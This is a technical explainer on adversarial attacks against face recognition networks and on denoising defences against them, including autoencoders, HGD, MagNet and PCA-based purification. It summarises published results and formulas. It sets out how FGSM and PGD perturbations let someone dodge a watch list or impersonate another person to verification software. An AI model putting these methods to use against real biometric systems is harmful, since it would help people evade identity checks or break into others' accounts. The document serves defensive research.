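# Denoising defences against adversarial attacks on face recognition networks

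## How face recognition networks decide, and how they are attacked

Face recognition software identifies the person in a photograph by comparing it with other photographs. Phones use it to unlock and to approve payments, and governments use it to stop people from getting a second passport or driving licence under another name. A neural network makes the comparison. Anyone who can calculate how an image-processing network responds to each pixel can change its output by altering a photograph too slightly for a human viewer to notice. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. A denoising defence tries to remove the alteration, either from the image before it reaches the network or from the intermediate results inside the network. Whether it succeeds depends on what the network computes and what the attacker may change.

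### From photograph to similarity score

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes this as one-to-one recognition. Identification, which is one-to-many, looks for a face among the people in a gallery. Both tasks use the same steps. A detector finds the face in the picture, and an alignment step moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of one network, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors. A neural network called the embedder then turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers.

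The software scales every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters, and takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as their similarity score:

s(x, r) = f(x) · f(r)

Here f is the embedder, x the new photograph and r the reference photograph on file. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the score exceeds a threshold t, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person. To identify someone, the software compares x with every photograph in the gallery and takes the highest score.

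A classifier with one class per person works when everyone the system has to recognise is in the training set. Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, call this a closed-set system. Verification then amounts to classifying both photographs and checking whether the labels agree. Most real systems are open-set, meaning they also handle people who were not in the training set and so have no class. For these people, the system can only compare how close two embeddings are. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, conclude that most defences built for general image classification are a poor fit for faces. A denoiser can bring an image back across a class boundary and still leave its embedding far from that of the original image.

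Most researchers in this field try to defend ArcFace, an embedder that Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in *ArcFace* (2018). It turns a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers. During training, a final classification layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, and the network learns to turn the embedding of each photograph towards the direction for the person shown. An ordinary classification loss falls little further once the right direction is clearly the nearest. ArcFace adds a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the embedding and the right direction before it computes the loss, so the network has to pull the embeddings of one person's photographs much closer together than classification alone would need. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the final layer.

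The margin also brings each person's embeddings closer together for people the network was not trained on. On test faces, the average angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of that person's embeddings was 28 degrees with the margin and 34 degrees without it. The nearest other person's centre was about 66 degrees away in both cases.

Those test faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people and an official list of 3,000 genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) and 3,000 impostor pairs (photographs of two different people). The other common test set, MegaFace, has photographs of 530 people to match against a gallery of a million images of 690,000 people, but studies of attacks tend to use only a small sample of it.

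### Thresholds and error rates

Two rates measure how often the software is wrong. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

Papers set the threshold in different ways. Tong and colleagues use the threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.001. Ren and colleagues use a cosine of 0.2 in several of their tests. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) use the threshold that works best on LFW and state it as a squared distance rather than a cosine. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine, so their figure of 1.432 for ArcFace corresponds to a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

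To compare systems without having to agree on a threshold, many papers report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate. A lower EER is better. Ren and colleagues measured an EER of 0.44% for ArcFace on clean LFW pairs.

### What the attacker computes

Someone on a watch list wants a genuine pair to fail. This is dodging, or "obfuscation" in Kilany and Mahfouz's terms. Someone who wants to get into another person's bank account needs an impostor pair to match, and this is impersonation. Against an open-set system both attacks come down to pushing one number. The attacker looks for a change δ to the photograph x:

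- dodging: make s(x + δ, r) as small as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- impersonation: make s(x + δ, r) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For dodging, r is another photograph of the same person, and for impersonation it is a photograph of the victim. Both formulas assume that the attacker has the exact reference photograph the system will use, which favours the attacker.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255, which Tong and colleagues use, lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget in this norm limits the total, so a few pixels may change a great deal if the rest hardly change.

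Papers also rescale the L2 norm in different ways, so their figures must be converted to a common scale before two defences can be compared. Yang and colleagues divide the norm by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value. Ren and colleagues divide it by the norm of the image and allow a ratio of 0.04. For an image whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 128, that ratio corresponds to about 5 steps per value, or less if the values are centred on zero before the norm is taken.

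The quickest way to spend an L-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker runs both photographs through the embedder, computes the score, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient, which tells for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the score. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full ε. For dodging,

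x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r))

and for impersonation the minus becomes a plus.

A small example shows why such tiny changes are enough. Take a genuine pair with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.284. An aligned colour crop has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Suppose that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the entries of the gradient have an average size of 0.0012. This number is invented for the example. Moving every value by two steps out of 255, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by roughly

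37,632 × 0.0012 × 2/255 ≈ 0.35

and the new score is 0.25. The pair no longer matches, although no pixel value has moved by more than two steps. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation of adversarial examples: the budget per pixel stays fixed while the effect grows with the number of pixels.

If every value instead moves by the same two steps, but up or down at random, the perturbation is the same size in either norm, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is zero. If the gradient entries are all about the same size, the typical change is 0.002, which is smaller than before by a factor of √37,632, or about 194, and the pair still matches comfortably.

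The invented gradient is about right. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest FGSM budget that would fool ArcFace on each pair and found a median of 1.97 steps for dodging and 1.42 for impersonation.

FGSM takes one long step on the strength of a gradient that is accurate only near the start. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that its purpose was speed, and that it does not look for the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing, takes many short steps:

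1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that helps the attack.
4. Pull any value that has strayed further than ε from the original back to that limit. This is the projection. (With an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length instead.)
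5. Return to the second step, usually 20 to 40 times in all.

FGSM is the special case of PGD with one step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small images of objects, not from embedders. It also depends on the gradients being informative, and a denoiser in front of the network can make them less so.

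Two other attacks are common. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step that would reach the decision boundary (for a pair of faces, the threshold), and repeats until the decision flips. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once the decision has flipped. An embedder has no class outputs, so Yang and colleagues had to rewrite the penalty in terms of embedding distance.

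When the attacker has full access to the network, Yang and colleagues' measurements mostly show impersonation to be easier than dodging, although they call it generally harder. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, impersonation needed a smaller median change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen embedders they tested. For ArcFace, the typical change per pixel value was 0.64 steps for impersonation and 0.79 for dodging. The position of the match threshold probably explains this. Unrelated faces score near 0, so an impostor pair's score has to rise by only about 0.28 to count as a match, while a typical genuine pair's score has to fall by more than that to stop matching.

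### How an error rate can pass 50%

Ren and colleagues attacked the undefended ArcFace at their budget of 0.04 and obtained these equal error rates:

| Test set | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% |
| MegaFace | 1.31% | 50.87% | 95.41% | 99.09% |

The EER can approach 100%, although random guessing would give 50%, because the test attacks every pair in the direction of the wrong answer. Ren and colleagues alter one photograph in each pair, using a dodging attack on genuine pairs and an impersonation attack on impostor pairs. Suppose that genuine pairs scored around 0.6 before the attack and impostor pairs around 0. Afterwards the genuine pairs may score around −0.1 and the impostor pairs around 0.7. With a threshold anywhere between the two groups, nearly every genuine pair falls below it and nearly every impostor pair lies above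 it, so both error rates are equal and close to 100%.

An EER of 99.71% therefore means that almost every attacked impostor pair scores higher than almost every attacked genuine pair. It is not the share of break-ins that a bank would see, since no bank faces attackers on every pair at once, and none would move its threshold to suit them. Resetting the threshold after denoising is a separate problem. A defence can also lower the EER without restoring anyone's identity. A denoiser that turned every face into the same grey blur would bring it down from 99.71% to 50%, which is the level of chance.

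### Three attacker positions

A denoiser may face a perturbation that was not designed to fool any network, one designed to fool the embedder alone, or one designed to fool the embedder and the denoiser together. Results differ so much between these cases that a robustness figure is hard to use without knowing which case it describes.

| Position | Where the perturbation comes from | Names in papers |
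|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance; there is no attacker | Gaussian noise, general perturbation |
| Defence-unaware | An attack on the undefended embedder | Offline, grey-box |
| Adaptive | An attack on embedder and defence together | Online, white-box |

The table includes random noise because many denoisers are trained on it and it is the easiest test to run. The coin-toss calculation suggests that passing this test is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, and an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this. They trained a digit classifier on images with a random change of plus or minus ε at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without such training. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

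Ren and colleagues define the other two positions formally. Let M be the recognition model and M* the same model with the defence in place. The offline attacker picks the perturbation that does the most damage to M, and the tester then feeds the result to M*. The online attacker picks the perturbation that does the most damage to M*. If the defence contains a random or non-differentiable step, the online attacker needs a way to get a gradient through it, and the outcome can depend on how well the tester handles this. Ren and colleagues argue that the online figure is more important because, once the defence is installed, only M* can be attacked. That seems right, although an offline attack remains a realistic threat from someone who prepared a photograph earlier or has not noticed the denoiser.

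The term "white-box" has more than one definition. Kilany and Mahfouz use it for an attacker who knows everything, including the defence, while Yang and colleagues define it by access to the recognition model's architecture, parameters and gradients. Under the second definition, researchers can run PGD with full knowledge of the bare embedder, pass the images through a denoiser afterwards and call the test white-box, even though the attacker is defence-unaware. It is safer to check the formula, or failing that the code, to see whether the gradient passes through the denoiser.

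In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network. The attacker may send queries to the live system and observe its decisions. Ren and colleagues run such an attack and count it as online, because the defence is part of the system being queried. Or the attacker may build a substitute network, attack that and hope that the perturbation transfers to the real one. Tong and colleagues tried transfer attacks with no knowledge of the training data or the architecture, and dodging attempts with PGD images still succeeded 26% of the time on the open-set version of VGGFace and 55% on that of FaceNet. They conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones, which holds for their attacks with stickers, printed glasses frames and face masks. But PGD, which makes the kind of faint change across the whole image that a denoiser is meant to remove, succeeded more often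 against the closed-set versions of the same two networks, at 40% and 83%.

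## Training a denoising autoencoder to sit before the embedder

A denoising autoencoder is the easiest denoiser to add to a face recognition system. It takes the aligned face crop and returns a crop of the same size, which goes to the embedder in place of the original, so the embedder doesn't need to change. To train the autoencoder, a developer adds noise to clean photographs, which don't need identity labels, and adjusts the network until its output for each noisy copy resembles the original.

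### What squared error teaches the network

Write x for a clean photograph, n for the noise, y = x + n for the noisy copy and D for the denoiser. The usual training objective is the mean squared error:

minimise E ‖D(x + n) − x‖²

where E is the average over photographs and noise. Many clean photographs could have produced the same y, and D has to give one answer for all of them. The answer with the smallest expected squared distance to a set of possibilities is their mean. So the best possible denoiser is

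D*(y) = E[x | y]

which is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind y, weighted by how probable each one is. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove this for Gaussian noise and describe the result as a weighted average over the neighbourhood of y. The more noise, the larger the neighbourhood.

For Gaussian noise with variance σ² per pixel, there is a second way to write this average. Let p(x) be the density of clean images and p_σ(y) the density of noisy ones, which is p blurred by the noise:

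p_σ(y) = ∫ N(y − x; σ²) p(x) dx

Here N is the Gaussian density. Differentiating it with respect to y multiplies it by −(y − x)/σ². The rest of the derivation, which follows *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026), is short:

∇p_σ(y) = −(1/σ²) ∫ (y − x) N(y − x; σ²) p(x) dx = −(1/σ²) · p_σ(y) · (y − E[x | y])

Dividing by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives

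E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

This is Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. It means that the best denoiser moves the noisy image slightly towards images that occur more often. The formula is exact at every noise level. Alain and Bengio's version uses the density of the clean images instead, and holds only as the noise goes to zero.

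Suppose that clean photographs vary along some direction in image space, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation τ. By the formula, the denoiser then keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any deviation from the average along that direction. With noise of σ = 5 steps out of 255, it keeps 94% of a deviation where photographs vary by 20 steps, and 14% where they vary by 2. These fractions are the same whether the deviation comes from the person's face, from noise or from an attack, so a perturbation that resembles natural variation between photographs passes through almost unchanged.

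The network may not have learned to remove an attack even where the formula would. On a grey crop of 12,544 pixels, Gaussian noise has a total length of about √12,544 · σ = 112σ, but it typically reaches only σ along any single direction chosen in advance. This is why random changes barely moved the score in the earlier example. An attack of the same total length puts all 112σ into one direction. The formula still defines a best answer for such an image, but the network learns to undo the kind of noise in its training set, which contains no examples of this kind.

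The objective also has no term for identity. It weights every pixel equally and does not include the embedder, the score or the threshold. If each eye fills a patch of 24 by 12 pixels, the two eyes account for less than 5% of the terms in the sum. An error on an eyelid adds no more to the loss than an equal error in the background, even if it moves the embedding much further.

### A worked example for faces

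Ren and colleagues trained a small denoising autoencoder on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs. In their defence it only speeds up the training of another component, but they also tested it alone. Each layer applies 3-by-3 filters. The encoder's filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height, and the decoder's layers double them.

| Stage | Output size | Numbers in it |
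|---|---|---|
| Grey input image | 112 × 112 × 1 | 12,544 |
| Convolution 1 | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| Convolution 2 | 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 |
| Convolution 3 (the code) | 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 |
| Transposed convolution 1 | 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 |
| Transposed convolution 2 | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| Transposed convolution 3 | 112 × 112 × 1 | 12,544 |

The code holds four times as many numbers as the image, so the middle layer does not compress anything, even though the network looks like a funnel with a narrow middle when drawn. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) points out that an autoencoder under no restriction can learn to copy its input, which would be useless. The old remedy was to give the middle layer fewer units than the input. Here only the training noise discourages copying. A network that copied its noisy input y would leave all the noise in place, giving a mean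 squared error of σ² per pixel, and it can do better only by predicting each pixel partly from its neighbours.

Given the filter sizes and strides, each output pixel depends on an input patch at most about 23 pixels wide. Such a network can learn what skin or the edge of an eyelid usually looks like, but it cannot compare one eye with the other or use the rest of the face to reconstruct a damaged mouth.

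Ren and colleagues set the length of the training noise to 0.04 of the length of the image, the same ratio as their attack budget and roughly 5 steps per pixel. The noise matches the attack in size but not in direction. They do not state the loss, and their list of layers includes no skip connections (shortcuts from encoder to decoder), so anyone rebuilding the network has to choose a loss and decide whether to add skip connections.

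### Predicting the picture or predicting the noise

The network can output the clean picture directly. Or it can output an estimate g(y) of the noise, which the software subtracts:

D(y) = y − g(y)

The best possible D is the same whether the network predicts the clean image or the noise. A network that predicts the image has to reconstruct every pixel from its encoding, while one that predicts the noise only has to correct the input photograph. If g returns zero, D returns the photograph unchanged.

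In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) compared the two designs on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a plain convolutional autoencoder and a U-net in front of the Inception v3 classifier. Their U-net predicts the noise and has skip connections that carry fine detail from each encoder layer straight to the decoder layer of the same resolution. They trained both networks on attacked images with a pixel loss.

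The plain autoencoder changed clean images more than a weak attack did, by 0.0360 on average compared with 0.0177 for an attack with a budget of 4 steps. It lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%, whereas with the U-net accuracy was 75.3%. The U-net both predicted the noise and added skip connections, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, also chose a U-net, arguing that a narrow middle layer blurs images that are more complex. They add that the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images limits how well the defence can work on attacked ones.

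The U-net's shortcuts preserve the photograph, but they also preserve whatever an attacker has added to it. On images attacked with a budget of 16 steps, the U-net cut the average pixel error by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet the classifier got 13.8% of them right, compared with 14.4% when there was no defence. The plain autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net, but the classifier got 36.7% right.

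### How a small residue grows

To find out why cleaner images did not help, Liao and colleagues compared the denoised image x̂ with the clean image x at each layer l of the classifier:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l is the output of layer l. Liao and colleagues averaged this relative error over 30 attacked images. The U-net's output had a small error at the pixel level, but the error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the error for the attacked images before denoising, and much higher than the error for images with random noise. They call this growth error amplification.

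Each layer of the network stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others, and an attack perturbs the image in the directions that the layers together stretch most. A denoiser that removes only part of the perturbation can leave a weaker copy in the same direction, which the network still stretches. A relative error that grows by 10% per layer is 117 times larger after 50 layers. Random errors of the same size left by the denoiser mostly lie in directions that the network stretches less.

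The same thing can happen to a similarity score. In the earlier example, an FGSM change of two steps per pixel value was enough to stop a genuine pair from matching. Suppose the attacker moves every value by eight steps and a denoiser undoes three quarters of each change. This removes almost 94% of the perturbation, measured by squared error, but leaves the two-step attack, so the pair still fails to match.

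### Measuring the loss inside the network

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which Liao and colleagues built in response, keeps the U-net and changes the loss:

L = ‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

where x′ is the attacked image and the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute differences. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient runs back through the classifier into the denoiser. A leftover error that the classifier would amplify now costs a lot, and one that it would ignore costs almost nothing. Liao and colleagues tried this loss on the last convolutional layer and on the logits, the raw class scores that come just before the probabilities. They also tried an ordinary classification loss, which needs labelled images. Classification accuracy on ImageNet was:

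| Training loss of the U-net | Clean | Attacked, 4 steps | Attacked, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Class labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

Every row with a denoiser uses the same architecture, so the jump from 13.8% to 69.2% comes from the change in loss. These attacks are generated without taking the denoiser into account, as the paper states in a footnote, although it calls them white-box.

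It is less clear that HGD removes noise. Its output was further from the clean image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image was. Liao and colleagues plotted what each denoiser subtracted against what the attacker added and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the denoiser trained with the pixel loss, which means it removed only part of the perturbation. The slope was above 1 for the logit loss, with wide scatter. They conclude that HGD partly cancels the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

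That perturbation does not seem to be specific to one network. A denoiser trained through Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% at 16 steps, and one trained through the ResNet itself raised it to 72.9%. On 250 classes absent from the denoiser's training, HGD raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7%. This is somewhat encouraging for open-set face recognition, but the classifier had already learned all 1,000 classes, whereas an embedder has to handle people it has never seen.

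An embedder has no logits after training. The obvious substitute is a cosine loss on the embedding:

L = 1 − f(D(x′)) · f(x)

This loss has a direct link to the decision. If c is the cosine between the restored embedding and the clean one, then the score against any reference photograph r changes by at most the distance between the two embeddings:

|s(D(x′), r) − s(x, r)| ≤ √(2 − 2c)

A cosine of 0.98 limits the change to 0.2, and 0.995 limits it to 0.1. No pixel loss gives such a limit. But the limit applies only to images on which the developer has measured c, and HGD's results on classifiers do not show how high c would get on faces. The denoiser may also learn changes that suit one embedder but cause errors in another.

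Adding a pixel term to the loss keeps the output close to the photograph. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) combines pixel error with errors at three depths of VGG-16, a standard classifier separate from the protected network, and divides each term by its number of entries. Under defence-unaware PGD, accuracy was 83.0% on handwritten digits and 38.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, compared with 83.3% and 42.2% reported for HGD. Sivamani's autoencoder compresses each 784-pixel image into 32 numbers, so its slightly lower accuracy may be unrelated to the loss.

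### Gaussian noise or attacks as training noise

Gaussian noise takes little compute to generate, needs no attack code and cannot tie the denoiser to one attack method, which is why Ren and colleagues avoid adversarial images in training. But the choice of noise still affects what the denoiser can repair. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, show a digit and a photograph of a dog, each under six attacks. An autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise repaired the digit after four of the attacks and the dog after three. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, repaired the digit after three and the dog after five. Two images are too few to measure the effect, but the pattern is what we would expect from the training objective. Chow and colleagues therefore run several denoisers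 and take a majority vote.

Training on attacked images adds the missing perturbation directions to the training set. For HGD, Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 clean ones, using FGSM and its iterated form against three classifiers, with perturbation budgets of 1 to 16 intensity steps. They say the result depends on how representative these attacks are. All of the attacks target classifiers without a denoiser, so the training set contains none that become possible once the denoiser is in place.

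Li and colleagues generate those attacks during training. At each training step they run PGD against the denoiser and the classifier together, and then update the denoiser alone:

minimise E[ max_δ L(F(D(x + δ)), label) + λ · d(D(x), x) ]

F is the fixed classifier, L its classification loss, δ a perturbation within the budget, and d a measure of how much the denoiser changes a clean image. λ was set to 0 for handwritten digits and to 1 for CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy needs the protection. Generating attacks throughout training typically makes training 10 to 30 times slower. On digits, accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack was 94.8%, compared with 1.3% for HGD. Digits are a much easier problem than faces, and a face version would need a loss on similarity scores in place of L. Still, anyone who expects informed attackers has good reason to accept the slower training, because training on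 Gaussian noise or ready-made attacks doesn't account for them.

### MagNet: repair small changes, refuse large ones

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assume that natural images lie near a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image off it. Their reformer, an autoencoder trained only on normal images, is meant to pull the image back. For CIFAR-10 it has three convolutional layers that never reduce the resolution, so here too the training noise has to prevent the network from copying its input. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6 steps out of 255.

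MagNet's autoencoder can correct only images that are close to normal ones, so MagNet also has detectors that reject images too far away. One kind measures the reconstruction error ‖x − D(x)‖, the distance between the image x and the autoencoder's output D(x). An autoencoder should reproduce a normal image well and an abnormal one badly. Meng and Chen set the threshold using only normal images, so that the detector wrongly rejects at most 0.5% of them on CIFAR-10. A second kind catches attacks with a small reconstruction error. It runs the classifier on both x and D(x) and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.

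The reformer and the detectors complement each other against an attacker unaware of the defence. As Meng and Chen strengthened the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired fewer images and the detectors caught more. Neither works at its best against moderate attacks, but their combined success rate stayed above 80%. An attacker who knows the autoencoder defeats the reformer almost every time. Meng and Chen therefore train eight autoencoders, with a term in the loss that pushes their outputs apart, and pick one at random for each image.

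The second detector relies on class probabilities, which an embedder does not produce. For faces, it could instead use the cosine similarity between f(x) and f(D(x)), treating a low value as a sign of an attack. The developer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Meng and Chen count every refused attack as a success for the defence, which makes sense for a bank trying to keep an impostor out. But a person dodging a watch list succeeds if the software treats a refused photograph as "no match", so in that case a refusal should lead to a new photograph or a human check.

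### Faults that show without an attack

Blurred eyes and mouths are the easiest fault to see. In Meng and Chen's example images, the attack looks like patternless noise, but the error that remains after the reformer has the shape of the original object. On a face, such errors would fall on the eyelids, nostrils and lips. Training with squared error causes only part of the blur. At a noise level of 5 steps, the best possible denoiser averages away details fainter than the noise, such as skin texture and fine lines, but leaves strong edges almost intact. If the eyes are visibly blurred at that level, the likelier causes are a middle layer that is too narrow, a network that is too small, or too little training.

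Lost identity detail may not be visible. The autoencoder in Ren and colleagues' test raised ArcFace's equal error rate on clean LFW pairs from 0.44% to 2.18%, despite its large code. The conversion to grey explains little of this, because another of their methods, a linear projection with 2,000 components, also works on grey images and had a rate of 0.53%. Developers can check for this problem by comparing f(D(x)) with f(x) on clean photographs. The average cosine can hide a minority of faces that change a great deal, so the lowest values are worth checking too.

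A denoiser that copies perturbations through has the opposite fault, and its output looks excellent because it is nearly identical to the input. Liao and colleagues' straight-line fit detects this. The developer adds a known perturbation, records what the denoiser subtracts, and fits a line to the subtracted values against the added ones. A slope near 0 means that the denoiser is copying the perturbation, and a slope near 1 with little scatter means that it is removing it. The developer needs to run the fit on computed perturbations as well as random ones, because a network trained on Gaussian noise may remove most random perturbations but let computed ones through.

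## Projecting or regenerating the face image

Purification uses a model of clean faces to replace a photograph with a nearby image that the model can produce, whereas a denoising autoencoder learns what to remove from the photograph. Most computed perturbations do not resemble any part of a face, so the model reproduces them poorly and the new image largely omits them, whichever attack they came from. The basic method requires clean photographs but no examples of attacks.

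The model represents faces in general, but the embedder has to recognise one person. A replacement image that keeps most of the photograph also keeps most of the perturbation. If it keeps little of the photograph, the model has to supply the rest of the face, and it can supply only average or invented features because it has no information about this person.

### Calculating the trade-off

Principal component analysis (PCA) models faces simply enough that this trade-off can be written as a formula. From a few thousand aligned photographs, PCA finds the direction in image space along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. These directions are called eigenvectors, and each looks like a ghostly face when displayed as an image. A photograph is the average face x_m plus some amount of each eigenvector.

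To purify a photograph x′, the software keeps the amounts for some of the eigenvectors and sets the others to zero. If the columns of the matrix B are the eigenvectors it keeps, the result is

x̂ = BBᵀ(x′ − x_m) + x_m

Suppose that x′ is a clean photograph x plus a perturbation δ. The squared error of the result then splits into two parts:

‖x̂ − x‖² = ‖BBᵀδ‖² + ‖(I − BBᵀ)(x − x_m)‖²

The first part is the perturbation that remains after projection, and the second is the part of the face that the projection has replaced with the average. Keeping one more eigenvector never reduces the first part or increases the second.

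Ren and colleagues tried this in front of ArcFace with the leading 200 eigenvectors and with the leading 2,000. The attacks were computed against ArcFace alone, and the equal error rates on LFW were:

| Eigenvectors kept | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.44% | 41.97% | 99.71% |
| 2,000 | 0.53% | 23.39% | 93.45% |
| 200 | 9.06% | 9.42% | 22.93% |

After projecting the face image onto 2,000 eigenvectors, the embedder recognises people almost as well as before, but PGD still succeeds. With 200 eigenvectors, FGSM barely raises the error rate, but the error rate on clean photographs is already twenty times that of the undefended network.

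A rough calculation gives similar results. A grey crop has 12,544 pixels, so a perturbation spread evenly over all directions would keep √(2,000/12,544), or 40%, of its length with 2,000 eigenvectors and 13% with 200. The attack budget was about 5 steps per pixel, so 2.0 or 0.6 steps would remain. In Yang and colleagues' tests, changes of 0.6 to 0.8 steps were typically enough to fool ArcFace, so 2,000 eigenvectors leave far more than the attacker needs and 200 leave about the minimum. Real perturbations are not spread evenly, and an attack that favours face-like directions will lose less.

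### Selecting eigenvectors for each photograph

PCA ranks the eigenvectors by how much photographs vary along them, and the ranking is the same for everyone. A person with an unusual feature may need an eigenvector from far down the list. In perturbation inactivation, the defence that Ren and colleagues propose, a network therefore makes a new selection for each photograph:

1. Before training, the developer computes the eigenvectors from clean photographs (Ren and colleagues used 5,000) and keeps the leading 2,500 as candidates.
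2. A convolutional network looks at the grey input photograph and outputs 2,500 probabilities, one for each candidate.
3. The software draws a random yes or no for each candidate with the given probability. The answers form a vector q of ones and zeros.
4. It projects the photograph onto the selected eigenvectors with the formula above, using B_q for B, and passes the result to the embedder.

During training the input is a clean photograph x with Gaussian noise added, x_n, and the network receives a reward for each selection:

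r(q) = −‖B_qB_qᵀ(x_n − x_m) − (x − x_m)‖₂ − λ‖q‖₀

The first term penalises the distance between the projected photograph and the clean one. In the second, ‖q‖₀ is the number of eigenvectors selected, and λ is 0.015. Penalising this number leaves an attacker who knows the defence fewer directions to work in.

A random draw has no gradient, so Ren and colleagues train the network with policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning. They draw several selections for a photograph and compare each reward with r₀, the average reward in the current batch:

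∇L ≈ −(1/k) Σ (r(qᵢ) − r₀) ∇P(qᵢ | x_n)

Here P is the probability the network gives to a selection. Each update makes selections with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting r₀ makes the updates less erratic. By the end of training, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the draws change little from one run to the next.

The reward also determines which eigenvectors the network should learn to keep. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so each contributes separately to the squared error. Keeping an eigenvector adds the noise along it to the error, while dropping it adds the face's deviation from the average along it. Ignoring the penalty, it is therefore best to keep an eigenvector when the face's deviation along it is larger than the noise. The ideal denoiser in the previous section shrank every deviation by some fraction. Perturbation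 inactivation instead keeps or removes each one entirely, so any part of an attack that lies along the selected eigenvectors remains at full strength.

Ren and colleagues describe the method as a search for an "immune space" of perturbations that hardly affect the embedder. They had noticed that noise at the top of a face crop moved the similarity score less than equally strong noise at the middle or bottom. But the reward favours directions in which the photograph can be reconstructed, without testing whether ArcFace tolerates changes there. Because the reward does not include the embedder, the same purifier can go in front of a different one without retraining, but the training does not measure identity.

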